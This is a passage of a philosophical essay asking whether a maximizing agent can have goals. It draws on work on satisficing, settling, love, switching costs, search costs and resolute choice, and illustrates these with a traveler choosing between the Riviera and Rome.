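An agent can value something without pursuing it. She could love music all her life, for example, even if none of her musical projects lasted a month. Her lasting values are therefore not the same as final goals, though one might argue that they are.

One could also define an agent's goal as the total of her values, weighted by the rates at which she would trade them against one another. This is reasonable with two values, since an agent who counts a coin as three stamps is plainly collecting stamps and coins. But with dozens of values, and rates that vary with how much of each she already has, the formula is only a long way of writing out her preference ranking, so saying that she pursues the total adds nothing to a description of her preferences.

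## Whether satisficers are more attached to their goals

A maximizer with many values gives up whatever it is working on as soon as something slightly better comes along. A satisficer seems more likely to have goals, because it can be content with what it has. If the traveler considers any town worth at least 8 a day good enough, the Riviera meets her standard at 10, and she may not care that Rome is worth 11.

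### The case for being content

The philosopher Michael Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends this attitude as a form of moderation. Like Simon, he uses the example of a man selling his house. The man asks for what he considers a good price, judging by what he paid, what houses cost where he is moving and what similar houses sell for. He could ask for somewhat more, but he is satisfied with a good enough price. He isn't worried that the house won't sell, he doesn't think a better price would take too much effort to find, and he isn't so rich that the extra money would mean nothing to him.

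Slote argues that a person may reasonably turn down something better that is within reach. Economists who wrote about satisficing generally did not go that far, and Slote quotes Simon's view that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. Slote imagines an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside her desk. She knows she would enjoy one, and she isn't on a diet or saving her appetite for dinner, but she declines because she is fine as she is. In case a snack seems too trivial to count, Slote adds the fairy-tale hero who has one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life, although he could have asked for more.

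A critic may say that these people are still getting what they most prefer, which is to go without the extra. Slote compares them to someone who sacrifices her life for others. She may be doing what she most wants, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is seeking her own greatest good. Similarly, the hero can admit that more money would benefit him and still not want it. This shows that a moderate person may fail to maximize his own good. But if utility is only an index of preference, he still maximizes utility, because the smaller sum has the higher utility for him.

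Slote's seller is also less attached to his good price than he first appears, because his contentment keeps him from striving for more but gives him no reason to refuse it. In a footnote, Slote denies that his view implies that a seller who is happy with $80,000 should turn down a firm offer of $90,000. Holding out for more money can look like "grubbing", but accepting a firm offer does not, and the seller can rarely be sure that he won't need the extra $10,000.

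### Two satisfactory offers

Slote reports an objection from the philosopher Philip Pettit that resembles Byron's point about the Zinfandel and the Shiraz. Pettit objects that a satisficer has a reason to choose an option that is good enough, but no reason to choose it over a better one. Schmidtz makes the same point with a seller who receives two satisfactory offers at once, of $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller cannot justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too, and whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it.

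Schmidtz holds that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognize clearly better reasons for an option she passed up. This condition does not require her always to optimize. A seller can meet it by accepting a satisfactory offer instead of waiting for others that may never come. He can even take the smaller of two offers if he prefers moderation, because the offers differ in how moderate they are.

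Slote describes another seller, whose buyer has made a firm bid and does not expect an answer for three or four days. This seller could wait for a higher bid at no risk, but he accepts immediately. Slote finds this reasonable. Schmidtz suspects that we agree only because turning down a good offer is dangerous in real housing markets and our intuitions don't change when a philosopher stipulates that there is no danger.

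Slote has two replies to Pettit. The first is that rational people often choose an option without a reason to prefer it to another. He recalls reading that the British statesman Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes deciding which of two staircases to take to a party, when he could sensibly have taken either. But the staircases were equally good, whereas one of the two offers is better than the other.

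His other reply is that a moderate person can choose less on the grounds that great wealth is much more than she needs. This reason identifies a difference between the options, so it answers Pettit for the fairy-tale wish. It is less convincing for the traveler. Rome at 11 a day is only slightly better than the Riviera, and it would be strange to turn Rome down as far more holiday than she needs.

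### Whether being settled already makes a difference

Greenspan's defense of the traveler depends on when the traveler chooses. While she is still at home, she has neither holiday, and a standard that both meet does not help her choose. Once she is happily settled on the Riviera, she already has a good enough holiday. Greenspan argues that we commonly treat such a threshold as a point where we may stop, since going above it might be nice but isn't necessary. The traveler may accept or decline Rome without being irrational. According to *We Are Optimizers*, Greenspan calls this "bird-in-hand satisficing", to contrast the satisfaction the traveler is already getting with the enjoyment she would have to wait for.

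This seems to avoid the objection. Schmidtz's seller has not accepted either offer, whereas the traveler is already on the Riviera and would have to move to Rome. So the traveler's two options differ in more than their value, but it is not obvious why this difference should give her a reason to stay.

Perhaps the traveler values being settled, because she has unpacked and knows the beach. *We Are Optimizers* develops this reply with an example in which seven days remain, and each day is worth 12 in Rome or 10 on the Riviera. The journey to Rome takes one day, and the hassle subtracts 2. Six days in Rome are worth 72, or 70 after the hassle, the same as seven days on the Riviera. A traveler who stays on these terms gives up nothing, so she isn't satisficing. But Greenspan's traveler agrees that moving would make her holiday better, so this reply doesn't defend her.

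Greenspan's defender could say instead that being settled changes which decisions need a reason. At home, the traveler has to pick a holiday, so she looks for a reason to favor one over the other. Once she is on the Riviera, she can stay without a reason to prefer it to Rome, unless something is wrong with the Riviera. Schmidtz could answer that she has already heard the offer and agreed that Rome is better, so refusing is a choice, and she should be able to give a reason for it.

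His answer is strongest when the option in hand is a sum of money. The seller might privately decide to accept $200,000 and then, an hour later and before telling anyone, be offered $210,000. If being settled justified a refusal, he could reasonably turn down the extra $10,000 because it came an hour late, even though refusing it would have been irrational if both offers had come together. That is hard to believe. Greenspan's view is more plausible for the traveler, who is already enjoying what she would give up, but that may be partly because we imagine that moving would spoil something, which the case rules out.

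Even if Greenspan is right, that does not settle whether the traveler has made the Riviera her goal. The woman who got off at the wrong station also has a good enough holiday if she is enjoying herself, so she too may decline Rome, although she never adopted the goal of staying on the Riviera. She can be content because of how things are going now, but having a goal depends partly on what one has adopted.

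### Two motives for refusing something better

People can refuse a better option for different motives, and the philosopher Chris Tucker argues in *How to think about satisficing* that defenders and critics of satisficing often talk past each other because they overlook this. He considers agents who know all their options and their own ranking of them. A satisficer aims at a certain amount of some good, less than she could get, and takes an option because it provides that amount. She must want that amount purely for its own sake, so someone who settles for a pleasant enough afternoon because this will make her whole life go best is not satisficing in Tucker's sense.

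Tucker calls it "motivated submaximization" when someone aims at the best but accepts less because of a competing consideration. For example, a mother might choose what is best for her family while admitting that another option would do more good overall. He thinks most defenses of satisficing, including Greenspan's, support only this. He also considers Slote's view close to it, because Slote's moderate person treats not needing more as a consideration against taking more.

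Tucker nevertheless defends satisficing in his stricter sense against Pettit and Schmidtz, who assume that an agent with a reason to take the better option must take it unless something weighs against doing so. Tucker replies that a reason may make a choice acceptable without making it wrong to refuse. He suggests that the advantage of a better option requires the agent to take it if the alternative is not good enough, and otherwise only permits her to take it. With a threshold of 8, a traveler in a town worth 6 would have to accept Rome at 11, but a traveler on the Riviera at 10 could accept or refuse. Tucker objects that his critics assume the opposite without arguing for it, though he doesn't claim to have proved his own view.

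Tucker's principle does not refer to time. Since both holidays are above 8, the traveler could also book the Riviera while still planning at home, even though she thinks Rome is better. The principle therefore meets the objection without Greenspan's claim that being settled matters. Anyone who thinks the traveler should book Rome while she is at home needs to add something to the principle.

Tucker's account also shows that a satisficer's reasons do little to attach her to the option she has. To explain how a satisficer can have a reason to pass up the best, he compares 9 million units of well-being with 9 million and 1. The 9 million are a very strong reason to choose the first option, but they are also a reason to choose the second, which includes them. Similarly, the satisficing traveler stays on the Riviera because it gives her 10 a day, but Rome would give her that and 1 more, so every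 reason she has to stay is also a reason to go. If her hotel closed and she had to move to a town worth 9, she would still have what she wanted.

Such a traveler has the goal of taking a holiday worth at least 8 a day. This goal is more definite than the maximizer's aim of getting the best, because she can tell when she has reached it without knowing what else is available. But being on the Riviera is not itself her goal. Likewise, a student who only wants a good enough career has a goal, but she is not yet committed to medicine.

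Now imagine a traveler who turns down Rome because she has set out to walk the whole coast and has two days to go. Rome would be a better holiday, but she can't finish the walk there. She refuses for the sake of a competing consideration, and her refusal shows attachment to a goal in a way that satisficing doesn't. But a refusal of this kind shows attachment to a goal only when the agent refuses for the sake of that goal. If she declined because she suspected that the ticket to Rome was stolen, we would learn that she is honest, but nothing about how she feels about the walk.

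*We Are Optimizers* objects that if a competing value is important enough to justify staying, staying is the best option. Tucker considers a similar objection about families and replies that something can affect how good a choice is without affecting how good the options are. The mother can put her family first without believing that their benefit makes the outcome better overall. The walker can also think that Rome would be the better holiday and still choose to finish her walk. If she counts the walk in her ranking, she becomes a maximizer who ranks her current goal first, and Rome is no longer a better option she has to resist.

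### Stopping a search and staying put

The traveler was not searching when she was offered Rome, so a rule for when to stop searching gives her no reason to refuse. The same goes for the satisficer in Schmidtz's cafeteria example, who takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. If the cook offers to exchange her meal for a better one at no charge after she sits down, she can accept without breaking her rule.

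A satisficer who accepts any improvement she is offered may move as often as a maximizer. The daily offers that took the maximizing traveler through seven towns could take her through them too. The two behave differently when they have to look for offers. If a traveler hears of a better town only by asking around the evening before, and asking has no downside, the maximizer will ask every evening and keep moving. The satisficer will never ask, so she will spend the whole week on the Riviera. She may look committed to the place, but she would leave if a waiter happened to mention Rome.

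Under a stronger rule, she would stay wherever she is as long as it is worth at least 8 a day. She would then turn down Rome, and even a town worth 16. But this rule would keep her just as firmly in a town she had reached by mistake, so it doesn't give her a goal of being anywhere in particular.

The rule also stops keeping the satisficer in place when things go badly. If rain lowers the Riviera to 7 a day, she is no longer content and starts looking for somewhere else. The woman walking the coast may put on a coat and continue. Even a maximizer may stay, if she judges that a search is unlikely to find anything better. Commitment often means getting through bad periods, and being content with what is good enough does not help with that.

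A satisficer's standard may also rise, as Simon noted, when good options prove easy to find. Schmidtz can easily understand this when people are setting goals, but he finds it harder to see why they should raise the standard by which they judge what they already have. He notes, though, that rising expectations often have that effect and can keep people from appreciating how well their lives are going. If hearing about Rome makes the traveler disappointed with anything below 11, she will lose the contentment that would have kept her from leaving.

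### Resolving to stick with something

According to Schmidtz's (2013) review, the political theorist Robert Goodin's *On Settling* (2012) distinguishes satisficing from genuine settling, a firmer attitude that involves resolving to stick with something. A settled person is not looking for anything else, though she may be somewhat open to new options and seldom rules out ever reconsidering.

Another review, The New Republic's *Should Striving Ever Stop?*, explains that Goodin values settling because it keeps some things fixed. People cannot decide everything at once, so they hold some things fixed in order to strive for others, and they have to settle on a goal before they can strive for it. Settling also has to last. Goodin illustrates this with a scene from *Goodfellas* in which a mother urges her son to find a nice girl and settle down, and he replies that he settles down almost every night.

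A resolution can attach someone to a goal in a way that contentment cannot. A traveler who has resolved to spend the week on the Riviera differs from one who arrived there by mistake, even if both are enjoying themselves equally. Her resolution applies even to offers she didn't seek, and it can keep her there through a wet week when she is not content at all. She may have taken the first place that was good enough, or compared every resort in Europe and picked the best. Either way, once she has resolved to stay, she no longer treats a slight advantage elsewhere as enough reason to leave.

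Goodin calls satisficing a sort of maximizing, and Schmidtz thinks this confuses a rule for stopping with the reason for having it. A man spending a weekend in Las Vegas might decide to put no more than $100 into roulette. He would then be maximizing within a budget, because he limits what he puts in. Or he might decide to quit if he ever gets $100 ahead, which is satisficing because he limits what he holds out for. He may adopt both rules for the same reason, such as keeping roulette from taking up his whole weekend, but they are still different rules.

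Schmidtz also thinks the contrast is partly a matter of words. He agrees there is something beyond ordinary satisficing, but he says we could equally call it something beyond ordinary settling. Goodin is thinking of settling into a career or a marriage and "loving it for what it is". But people can also resolve to stick with things they don't love. A man may resolve to stay in a dull job for five years so he can stop agonizing about it. His resolution gives him a goal, since it keeps him there when slightly better jobs come up, but it doesn't make him devoted to the work.

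The New Republic raises a problem about how firm a resolution should be. Settling on something is rational only if one is prepared to update in light of what one learns, but someone who is always prepared to update may not have settled. Goodin suggests keeping a "running tally" of anomalies at the back of one's mind. A few should not unsettle us, but a long list is a reason to reconsider.

This is sensible advice about problems with the option one has chosen. If the hotel is noisy, the beach is crowded and it rains, each problem makes the Riviera worse, and together they may be a good reason to leave. Rival offers don't add up this way. Three towns worth 11 a day give the traveler no more to gain than one does, because she can only be in one of them at a time. So she can't use the running tally to work out how good a single rival has to be before she should reconsider.

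### Trading up

Schmidtz's mention of marriage suggests a comparison with love. In his essay "Love's Bond" (1989), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who love their partners do not seek to trade up to better ones. Someone who kept watching for a slightly kinder or funnier person would not love the partner he had. Similarly, someone who would leave medicine for any slightly better career does not seem to have medicine as a goal.

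Nozick's account of love, which Smith (2011) sets out in *Romantic Love*, suggests why. Lovers want to form a "we". They pool some of their power to make decisions, so they choose together where to live and whether to have children. They also pool some of their well-being, which limits how well one of them can do while the couple does badly. Each comes to think of himself partly as one of the pair. On this account, a man who left for a slightly better partner would break up something he regards as part of himself. Comparing possible partners only by their qualities leaves out this loss.

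Goals can be part of how people see themselves, too. A surgeon may think of herself as a surgeon and count her patients' recoveries as her own successes. But surgery has no well-being to share with her and no wish to form a "we", and she doesn't betray it by switching to law. If leaving would betray anyone, it would be the patients or colleagues who depend on her. Smith notes that people who work together for a cause may want to form a "we" in Nozick's sense, but with one another rather than with the cause.

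The philosopher Harry Frankfurt has a broader account of love, which covers projects, ideals and causes as well as people. In Smith's summary, someone who loves a thing cares about it for its own sake and takes its interests as her own. She loves that particular thing rather than its qualities, so she would not transfer her love to an exact duplicate. She also cannot directly control her love. For example, someone who loves her Stradivarius cannot bring herself to burn it, however much she wants to heat the house.

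Some goals, like love, are directed at a particular thing. A novelist who has worked on a book for four years wants to finish that book and would not exchange it for a slightly better manuscript by someone else. Many goals are less particular. A man looking for a house would be just as happy with an identical one next door. A student who wants to become a doctor falls between these two cases. She may not mind which medical school trains her or which hospital employs her, but she doesn't regard a career in law as equivalent.

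Frankfurt's claim about control fits goals less well than it fits love. People often adopt goals by deciding to, and they can give them up for something much better without casting doubt on whether they ever had them. We would be more inclined to doubt that a man loved his wife if he left her for someone much better. If having a goal required the kind of attachment that love does, most people would have few goals.

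Frankfurt also describes caring, a wider attitude that he thinks includes love. As Smith explains it, someone who cares about a thing wants it to flourish and is committed to that desire, so she tends to keep the desire alive and strengthen its influence on what she does. She need not care about the thing for its own sake, and she may be able to stop caring by choice. Caring is a better model than love for most goals. When the offer of Rome arrives, the woman walking the coast may remind herself why she wanted to do the walk, and so stay interested in it.

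## What gives a maximizer reason to stay with a goal

A maximizer may stay with a goal because most changes take money, time or effort, even though neither contentment nor a resolution keeps it there. So far the traveler has been able to move to Rome without spending any of these, which made it easy to accept the premise that a maximizer drops any aim once something better is available. An agent that counts what a change requires may keep the same aim for years.

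### One part of life and life as a whole

Schmidtz distinguishes between local and global optimizing. Local optimizing is trying to make one part of your life, such as your career or housing, go as well as possible, and global optimizing is trying to do the same for your life as a whole. The two often conflict, because you can't use the time you spend comparing houses for anything else. A global optimizer therefore limits her narrower pursuits. She may give herself a month to find a house and then take the best one she has seen, even though a better one might come up for sale the week after.

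Slote complained that people who try to get the most out of every situation suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid. Schmidtz agrees but thinks the complaint applies only to local optimizing. Someone who exhausts herself looking for the best possible house is not making her life go as well as possible.

A maximizer may therefore spend most of her life not looking for improvements. But like the satisficer in the cafeteria, she will still accept one that comes to her without any effort. She needs a different reason to refuse it, such as the effort of making the change.

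### The cost of moving

Schmidtz's main example of a change that takes trouble to make is moving house. A person has to live in the new house and enjoy it for a while before the benefits make up for the trouble of moving. Someone who moved every month would keep going through that trouble without ever enjoying the better housing. Schmidtz concludes that such improvements need periods of stability between them, and that these periods require a disposition to be content for a while with what one has.

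Suppose that moving from the Riviera, at 10 a day, to Rome, at 11 a day, now takes 3 off the traveler's total. She gains 1 for each remaining day, so moving leaves her better off only if she has more than three days left. With five days left she would gain 2 overall, and with two days left she would lose 1. Even a maximizer would therefore stay unless Rome were better by more than 0.6 a day with five days left, or by more than 1.5 a day with two left.

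The cost also changes how she should respond to a series of offers. When moving was free and a better town came up every morning, she did best to move every day, for a weekly total of 91. At 3 a move, six moves leave her with 73, barely more than the 70 she would get by staying on the Riviera. If she knew all the offers in advance, she would do best to move only twice. She could move to the town worth 12 on the third day and the town worth 14 on the fifth, for a total of 80.

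Pursuing a goal can also raise how much better an alternative must be to justify switching. Suppose a medical student will retire in thirty years and values only the years she spends in practice. She needs one more year to qualify as a doctor but three to qualify as a lawyer. If a year of practicing medicine is worth 100, staying is worth 2,900. A year of practicing law would have to be worth more than about 107 for 27 years of it to be better. If both careers had required the same amount of training when she started, the slightest difference in their yearly value would have determined her choice. She now looks committed to medicine, although all that has changed is how much of the training she has completed.

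Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, offer a general model of such choices. An agent in state x considers moving to state y. Let g(x) and g(y) be the utility of each state per unit of time, t the time the agent would spend in y, and C the cost of the move. The move is worthwhile when

t × (g(y) − g(x)) ≥ ξ × C

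where ξ is the share of the cost that the agent insists on recovering. With five days left, the traveler's gain is 5 and her cost is 3. If ξ is 1, she moves. If ξ is 2, she stays, because she wants to recover the cost twice over and 5 is less than 6. If ξ is one half, she moves even with two days left, since her gain of 2 covers half the cost, although she ends up 1 worse off. A maximizer has a ξ of 1.

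Attouch and Soubeyran prove that an agent of this kind eventually settles down if its utility has an upper limit and the cost of each move is at least proportional to the distance moved. Each move must then bring at least a fixed gain per unit of distance, and the total gain is limited. If each move costs the traveler 3 and she always expects to spend five days in the next town, that town must be worth at least 0.6 a day more than the one she leaves. If no town is worth more than 16 a day, she can make at most ten moves from the Riviera.

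She ends up at a "rest point", a state from which no move is worthwhile. This state may be far from the best, and Attouch and Soubeyran compare rest points to habits and routines. When moving requires no sacrifice, only the best state is a rest point.

Their proof does not cover costs that shrink too fast as changes get smaller. Suppose the cost of a change is the square of its size. One change of size 1 costs 1, but ten changes of size 0.1 cost 0.01 each, or 0.1 altogether. A novelist who wouldn't give up her book for a screenplay in one step for a gain of 0.5 might still turn the book into a screenplay through ten small revisions that each gain her 0.05. So a maximizer can drift away from a project even when costs keep her from abandoning it outright.

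### The cost of looking

Search costs can also keep a maximizer with what she has, by stopping her from finding better options. Suppose she can see as many offers as she likes, each offer costs 2 to see, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the best offer so far is r, the chance that the next one beats it is (100 − r)/100, and an offer that beats it does so by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, (100 − r)²/200.

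This equals 2 when r is 80, because one offer in five is better than 80, by an average of 10. When r is below 80, seeing another offer is worth more than it costs, and when r is above 80, it is worth less. The best policy is therefore to accept the first offer of at least 80. On average she will see five offers, pay 10 for them and accept one worth 90, which leaves her with 80. If seeing an offer costs only 0.5, the cutoff rises to 90. If it costs nothing, no offer below 100 is good enough to accept.

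An observer might take the maximizer for a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. Schmidtz mentions a real satisficer, Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85 percent of them. The first house he saw scored 85, so he bought it and stayed. The maximizer stops for a different reason, so when the cost of looking falls, she raises her cutoff, while a satisficer may see no reason to change his.

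The maximizer can't find her cutoff without knowing how good the offers are likely to be. Schmidtz points out that getting this information can take more effort than it is worth. Someone choosing toothpaste may waste time by looking for the best brand, and also by working out exactly when to stop looking. He thinks even sophisticated optimizers have to satisfice somewhere.

### Rewards for those who stop looking

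Schmidtz adds that people may reach a point where they should stop looking for a better job or spouse, even if they would lose little by switching, because some rewards come only with genuine commitment. An employer may not want to train someone who is always interviewing elsewhere. In his review of Goodin's book, Schmidtz also mentions the value of being someone "around whom plans can be made". Someone who stays ready to leave misses out on such rewards, even if they never leave.

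How much this helps the maximizer depends on what earns the reward. If she only has to avoid interviews, she can still accept a better job that she is offered unasked. But some rewards go only to people who would turn that offer down. For example, a business partner might refuse to put his savings into a shared workshop unless he is sure that she won't leave for a slightly better opportunity next year. A maximizer would want his trust, but she would no longer need it once he had bought the tools.

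### Carrying out a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks a rational agent can earn such trust. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from David Hume in which two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen later will help first, but only if he expects help in return. The other farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbor. Once his own crops are in, helping would mean work with no benefit to him. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he won't help. His neighbor can work this out, so they harvest alone and both do worse.

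The farmer is a poor deceiver, so he needs to give a sincere assurance. He can't do that if he believes he will have no good reason to keep his word. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should ask which available course of action is best as a whole, rather than judge each act only by its effects from then on. Assuring his neighbor and then helping him is better than harvesting alone, and this gives the farmer a reason to help when the time comes.

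In earlier work Gauthier called this kind of agent a constrained maximizer. It seeks the best outcome for itself, but it cooperates with others when it expects them to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating them. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related idea for a single agent's plans over time, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out the plan she adopted, even if at some step she would prefer another action were she choosing afresh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), both men hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves her concerns best, which may not be to pick the best act every time.

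Resolute choice can be beneficial even when leaving carries no penalty. Suppose the traveler has a week on the Riviera, and a boat owner who is a good judge of sincerity will lend her his boat from Monday to Friday if he believes she will stay to crew for him at the weekend. The boat would raise the value of each of those days from 10 to 12. She knows that on Saturday she can move without penalty to Rome, where each day is worth 11.

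| What she does | Monday to Friday | Weekend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh on Saturday, so gets no boat | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| Pays 3 to make sure that she stays | 60 | 20 | 77 |
| Resolves to stay, and stays | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Borrows the boat, then leaves | 60 | 22 | 82 |

McClennen calls an agent "sophisticated" if she foresees what she will later choose and plans around it. A sophisticated traveler knows that she would leave on Saturday, so she might pay a hotelkeeper 3 to lock up her passport until Sunday night. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen argues that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay for such services when she could do better by holding herself to her plan. The resolute traveler stays until Sunday night without the hotelkeeper's help and saves the fee.

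### Defecting when the moment comes

McClennen's chapter opens with the objection that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, because at each step they will choose whatever looks best then. If so, the traveler can't get the 80 in the table, and 77 is the best she can do.

The social theorist Jon Elster raises a similar doubt, which Bruno Verbeek traces to Elster's definition of preference. Elster holds that an agent prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when she is offered both. By this definition, if the traveler stays on Saturday, she preferred to stay, so she cannot have resisted a preference for Rome. Elster advises people who expect temptation to use commitment devices such as the locked-up passport. But the definition rules out resolute choice without any evidence about what people can do. It also implies that a runner cannot get up at six while wanting more than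 anything to stay in bed.

Gauthier denies that being rational makes an act impossible. A rational person can do anything she would do if she had enough reason to, so the question is whether the traveler has enough reason to stay. A critic will say that she doesn't, because by Saturday she has had the use of the boat and would gain 2 by leaving. Gauthier replies that although she could sincerely promise to stay and later change her mind, she can't choose both together, because promising sincerely involves intending to stay. She therefore can't plan on getting 82. The best course she can choose is worth 80, and it includes staying for the weekend.

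The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide what he is thinking. One plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second man had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

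Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit answers with a version in which the disposition had once saved the man's life, so acquiring it did make his life go better, yet refusing the coconut would still be absurd. Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition is good for the agent when he acts. But then he could no longer defend keeping a promise once its benefits are in the past, as on Saturday, when being true to her word does nothing more for the traveler.

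Parfit's example shows that a sensible agent will give up a plan that has become disastrous, but it is less clear that she should give one up for a gain of 2. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who act on them will always do as well as possible. Intuitions also differ, as in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she would have the money before it was time to drink. Gauthier and McClennen hold that, having done well to form the intention, she should drink the toxin, but many people find this incredible.

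We can assess the premise about maximizers without deciding who is right. If the traveler leaves on Saturday, her behavior fits the premise. If she stays, she knowingly passes up an option that she ranks higher and could take without losing anything, so she is not a maximizer in the premise's sense. She may have good reasons to be resolute, and may do better by her own standards than a maximizer would. That would give an agent who cares about getting the best a reason not to be a maximizer, but it would not show that a maximizer can have a goal.

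Resolute choice also offers little help to the traveler in the original case. Nobody lent her a boat, and she gained nothing in advance by being ready to refuse Rome. In *Connections*, the next chapter of his book, McClennen says he has been defending resolute choice as the answer to "a very specific problem", which arises for agents whose way of evaluating options does not fit expected utility theory, and who may therefore fail to follow through on their own plans. The traveler's ranking fits the theory. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a commentary, McClennen also wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she carries it out. Once Rome is on offer, the traveler's ranking makes her plan to stay hard to defend.

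Bratman's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, gives a similar result. He holds that someone with a plan should consider how she will see things when the plan ends. A woman who keeps spending her retirement savings on small treats will regret it, so she should stick to her plan to save. A traveler who leaves the Riviera for five better days in Rome has nothing to regret. Bratman also thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. That pressure would favor staying only if a better offer does not count as a problem.

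### When leaving is free

If switching involves no hassle and staying brings no reward, a maximizer leaves. In the version of the case from *We Are Optimizers*, staying and moving are exactly equally good, so one unit of hassle more or less decides what the traveler does. If only the hassle of moving keeps her on the Riviera, it is doubtful that being there is her goal.

Suppose a tenant dislikes her flat but would have to pay a large penalty to break the lease. Every week she sees flats she would rather live in, yet she stays. She is persistent, but we wouldn't say that living in her current flat is her goal. Costs also give people who never adopted a goal a reason to stay. With two days left and a moving cost of 3, the woman who got off at the wrong station has as much reason to stay on the Riviera as a traveler who chose it a month ago.

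A defender of the maximizer may point out that adopting a goal often creates reasons to stay with it. The traveler who chose the Riviera has paid for a boat on Thursday and invited a friend for Friday, while the woman who got off at the wrong station has made no arrangements. It will therefore take a better offer to move the first traveler than the second, so adopting the goal affects what she does later. For many purposes this is enough. Her friend can count on finding her there on Friday, and he may not care whether she stays because she loves the Riviera or because she has paid for the boat.

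But the difference lasts only as long as the arrangements do. If the boat company refunds her deposit and her friend would be just as happy to meet in Rome, a maximizer will leave as readily as the woman who came by accident. A traveler whose goal was to spend the week on the Riviera would welcome the refund and stay, at least if Rome were only slightly better.

Leaving is hardly ever free, but a maximizer will leave for a small net gain even when it isn't. Suppose the traveler's current town is worth 10 a day, five days remain, and a town worth 10.7 a day becomes available. She loses 3 by moving but gains 3.5 over the five days, so she moves for the remaining 0.5. She would stay if the gain were smaller than the loss, but any gain above 3 is enough to make her leave.

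Psychological costs are harder to separate from goals. Attouch and Soubeyran include such costs in their model, among them those of renouncing an opportunity and escaping from a habit. The woman walking the coast might be miserable if she left for Rome with two days to go, and she could count her misery as a cost of leaving. Whether it shows that she has a goal depends on why she would be miserable. Suppose she could take a pill that would prevent the distress. If she has merely got used to walking every morning, she may take it and go to Rome, much as the tenant would move if her landlord waived the penalty. If she wants to finish the walk, the pill would not help, because the walk would still be unfinished. In ranking her options, she then gives weight to finishing for its own sake, and she could have that goal and be a maximizer, just as the stamp collector has the goal of collecting stamps.

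## Settling on a goal when no option is best

A maximizer that keeps a goal because of costs or rewards has still worked out which option is best and taken it. Sometimes it can't do this, either because every option has a better one or because it doesn't rank its options against one another. It may then have to settle on something to get anything at all, which would give even a maximizer a use for goals.

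### Wine that always improves

In a 1983 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. In Schmidtz's version, the bottle's owner is immortal. However long he has waited, he would do better, all things considered, to wait one more day. If each morning he chooses the better of today and tomorrow, he will never drink the wine.

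Schmidtz proposes that the immortal set himself a limit, such as drinking the wine by the end of the year, and then pick New Year's Eve. The immortal can't defend New Year's Eve as better than New Year's Day, but he can defend picking some day, because otherwise he would wait forever. This differs from choosing between two equally good staircases, since no two days are equally good.

The solution works only if the immortal still keeps to his limit on New Year's Eve. New Year's Day will still be better, and if he moves the limit whenever doing so would get him better wine, he will never drink it. An override threshold may not help. Suppose the wine gains 1 unit of value a day and he will change his date only for a gain of at least 3. He won't wait until January 1, but he will wait until January 3, and then until January 6. He has to stop considering days beyond the limit, however good they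 are.

A threshold is enough if the wine's value has an upper limit. Suppose its value on day n is 100 − 100/n, and the immortal will change his date only for a gain of at least 2. If his date is day 40, when the wine is worth 97.5, he may move it to day 200, when it is worth 99.5. No later day can add 2 to that, so he will drink the wine on day 200. Whatever date he starts with, he can change it only a limited number of times, because the wine is never worth more than 100.

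Even if the wine's quality has no upper limit, postponing once does no harm. If the immortal puts off drinking until New Year's Day and drinks the wine then, he gets a better wine than he planned, and it would be odd to call him irrational. He must pass up a better day at some point, but it need not be any particular day.

The traveler does not face this problem, even if the offers of better towns never end, because she enjoys each town before she leaves it. But the immortal gets nothing from the wine until he stops waiting and drinks it. A novelist who can always improve her manuscript with another day's work is in a similar position to the immortal if she cares only about the published book.

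### Options without a ranking

The philosopher Isaac Levi considers a man torn between pacifism and patriotism. Suppose the man must decide whether to enlist. As Schmidtz explains the case, either choice may be best by one of the man's ideals and worst by the other, and he need not believe that the one he makes is best all things considered.

Enlisting and refusing are not tied for someone torn between two ideals. If they were equally good, a slightly better posting would make enlisting the better option, but the person would probably still be torn. Standard decision theory excludes such cases by assuming that an agent ranks every pair of options. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum reports in *Acting and satisficing* that many philosophers find this assumption suspect.

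Schmidtz thinks people have good reason to risk these conflicts. Things they value for their own sake, as Kate values surgery, enrich their lives more, but also tend to become incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. A person can still reject options that serve none of his goals and pick from the rest. He may regret what he gave up, but Schmidtz notes that regret can fade as he grows into his choice, until an option he picked somewhat arbitrarily looks best to the person he has become. He then has a reason to stay with it that he lacked when he chose. But he has to stay with it long enough for this to happen, and his original ranking gives him no reason to.

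### A loss in two switches

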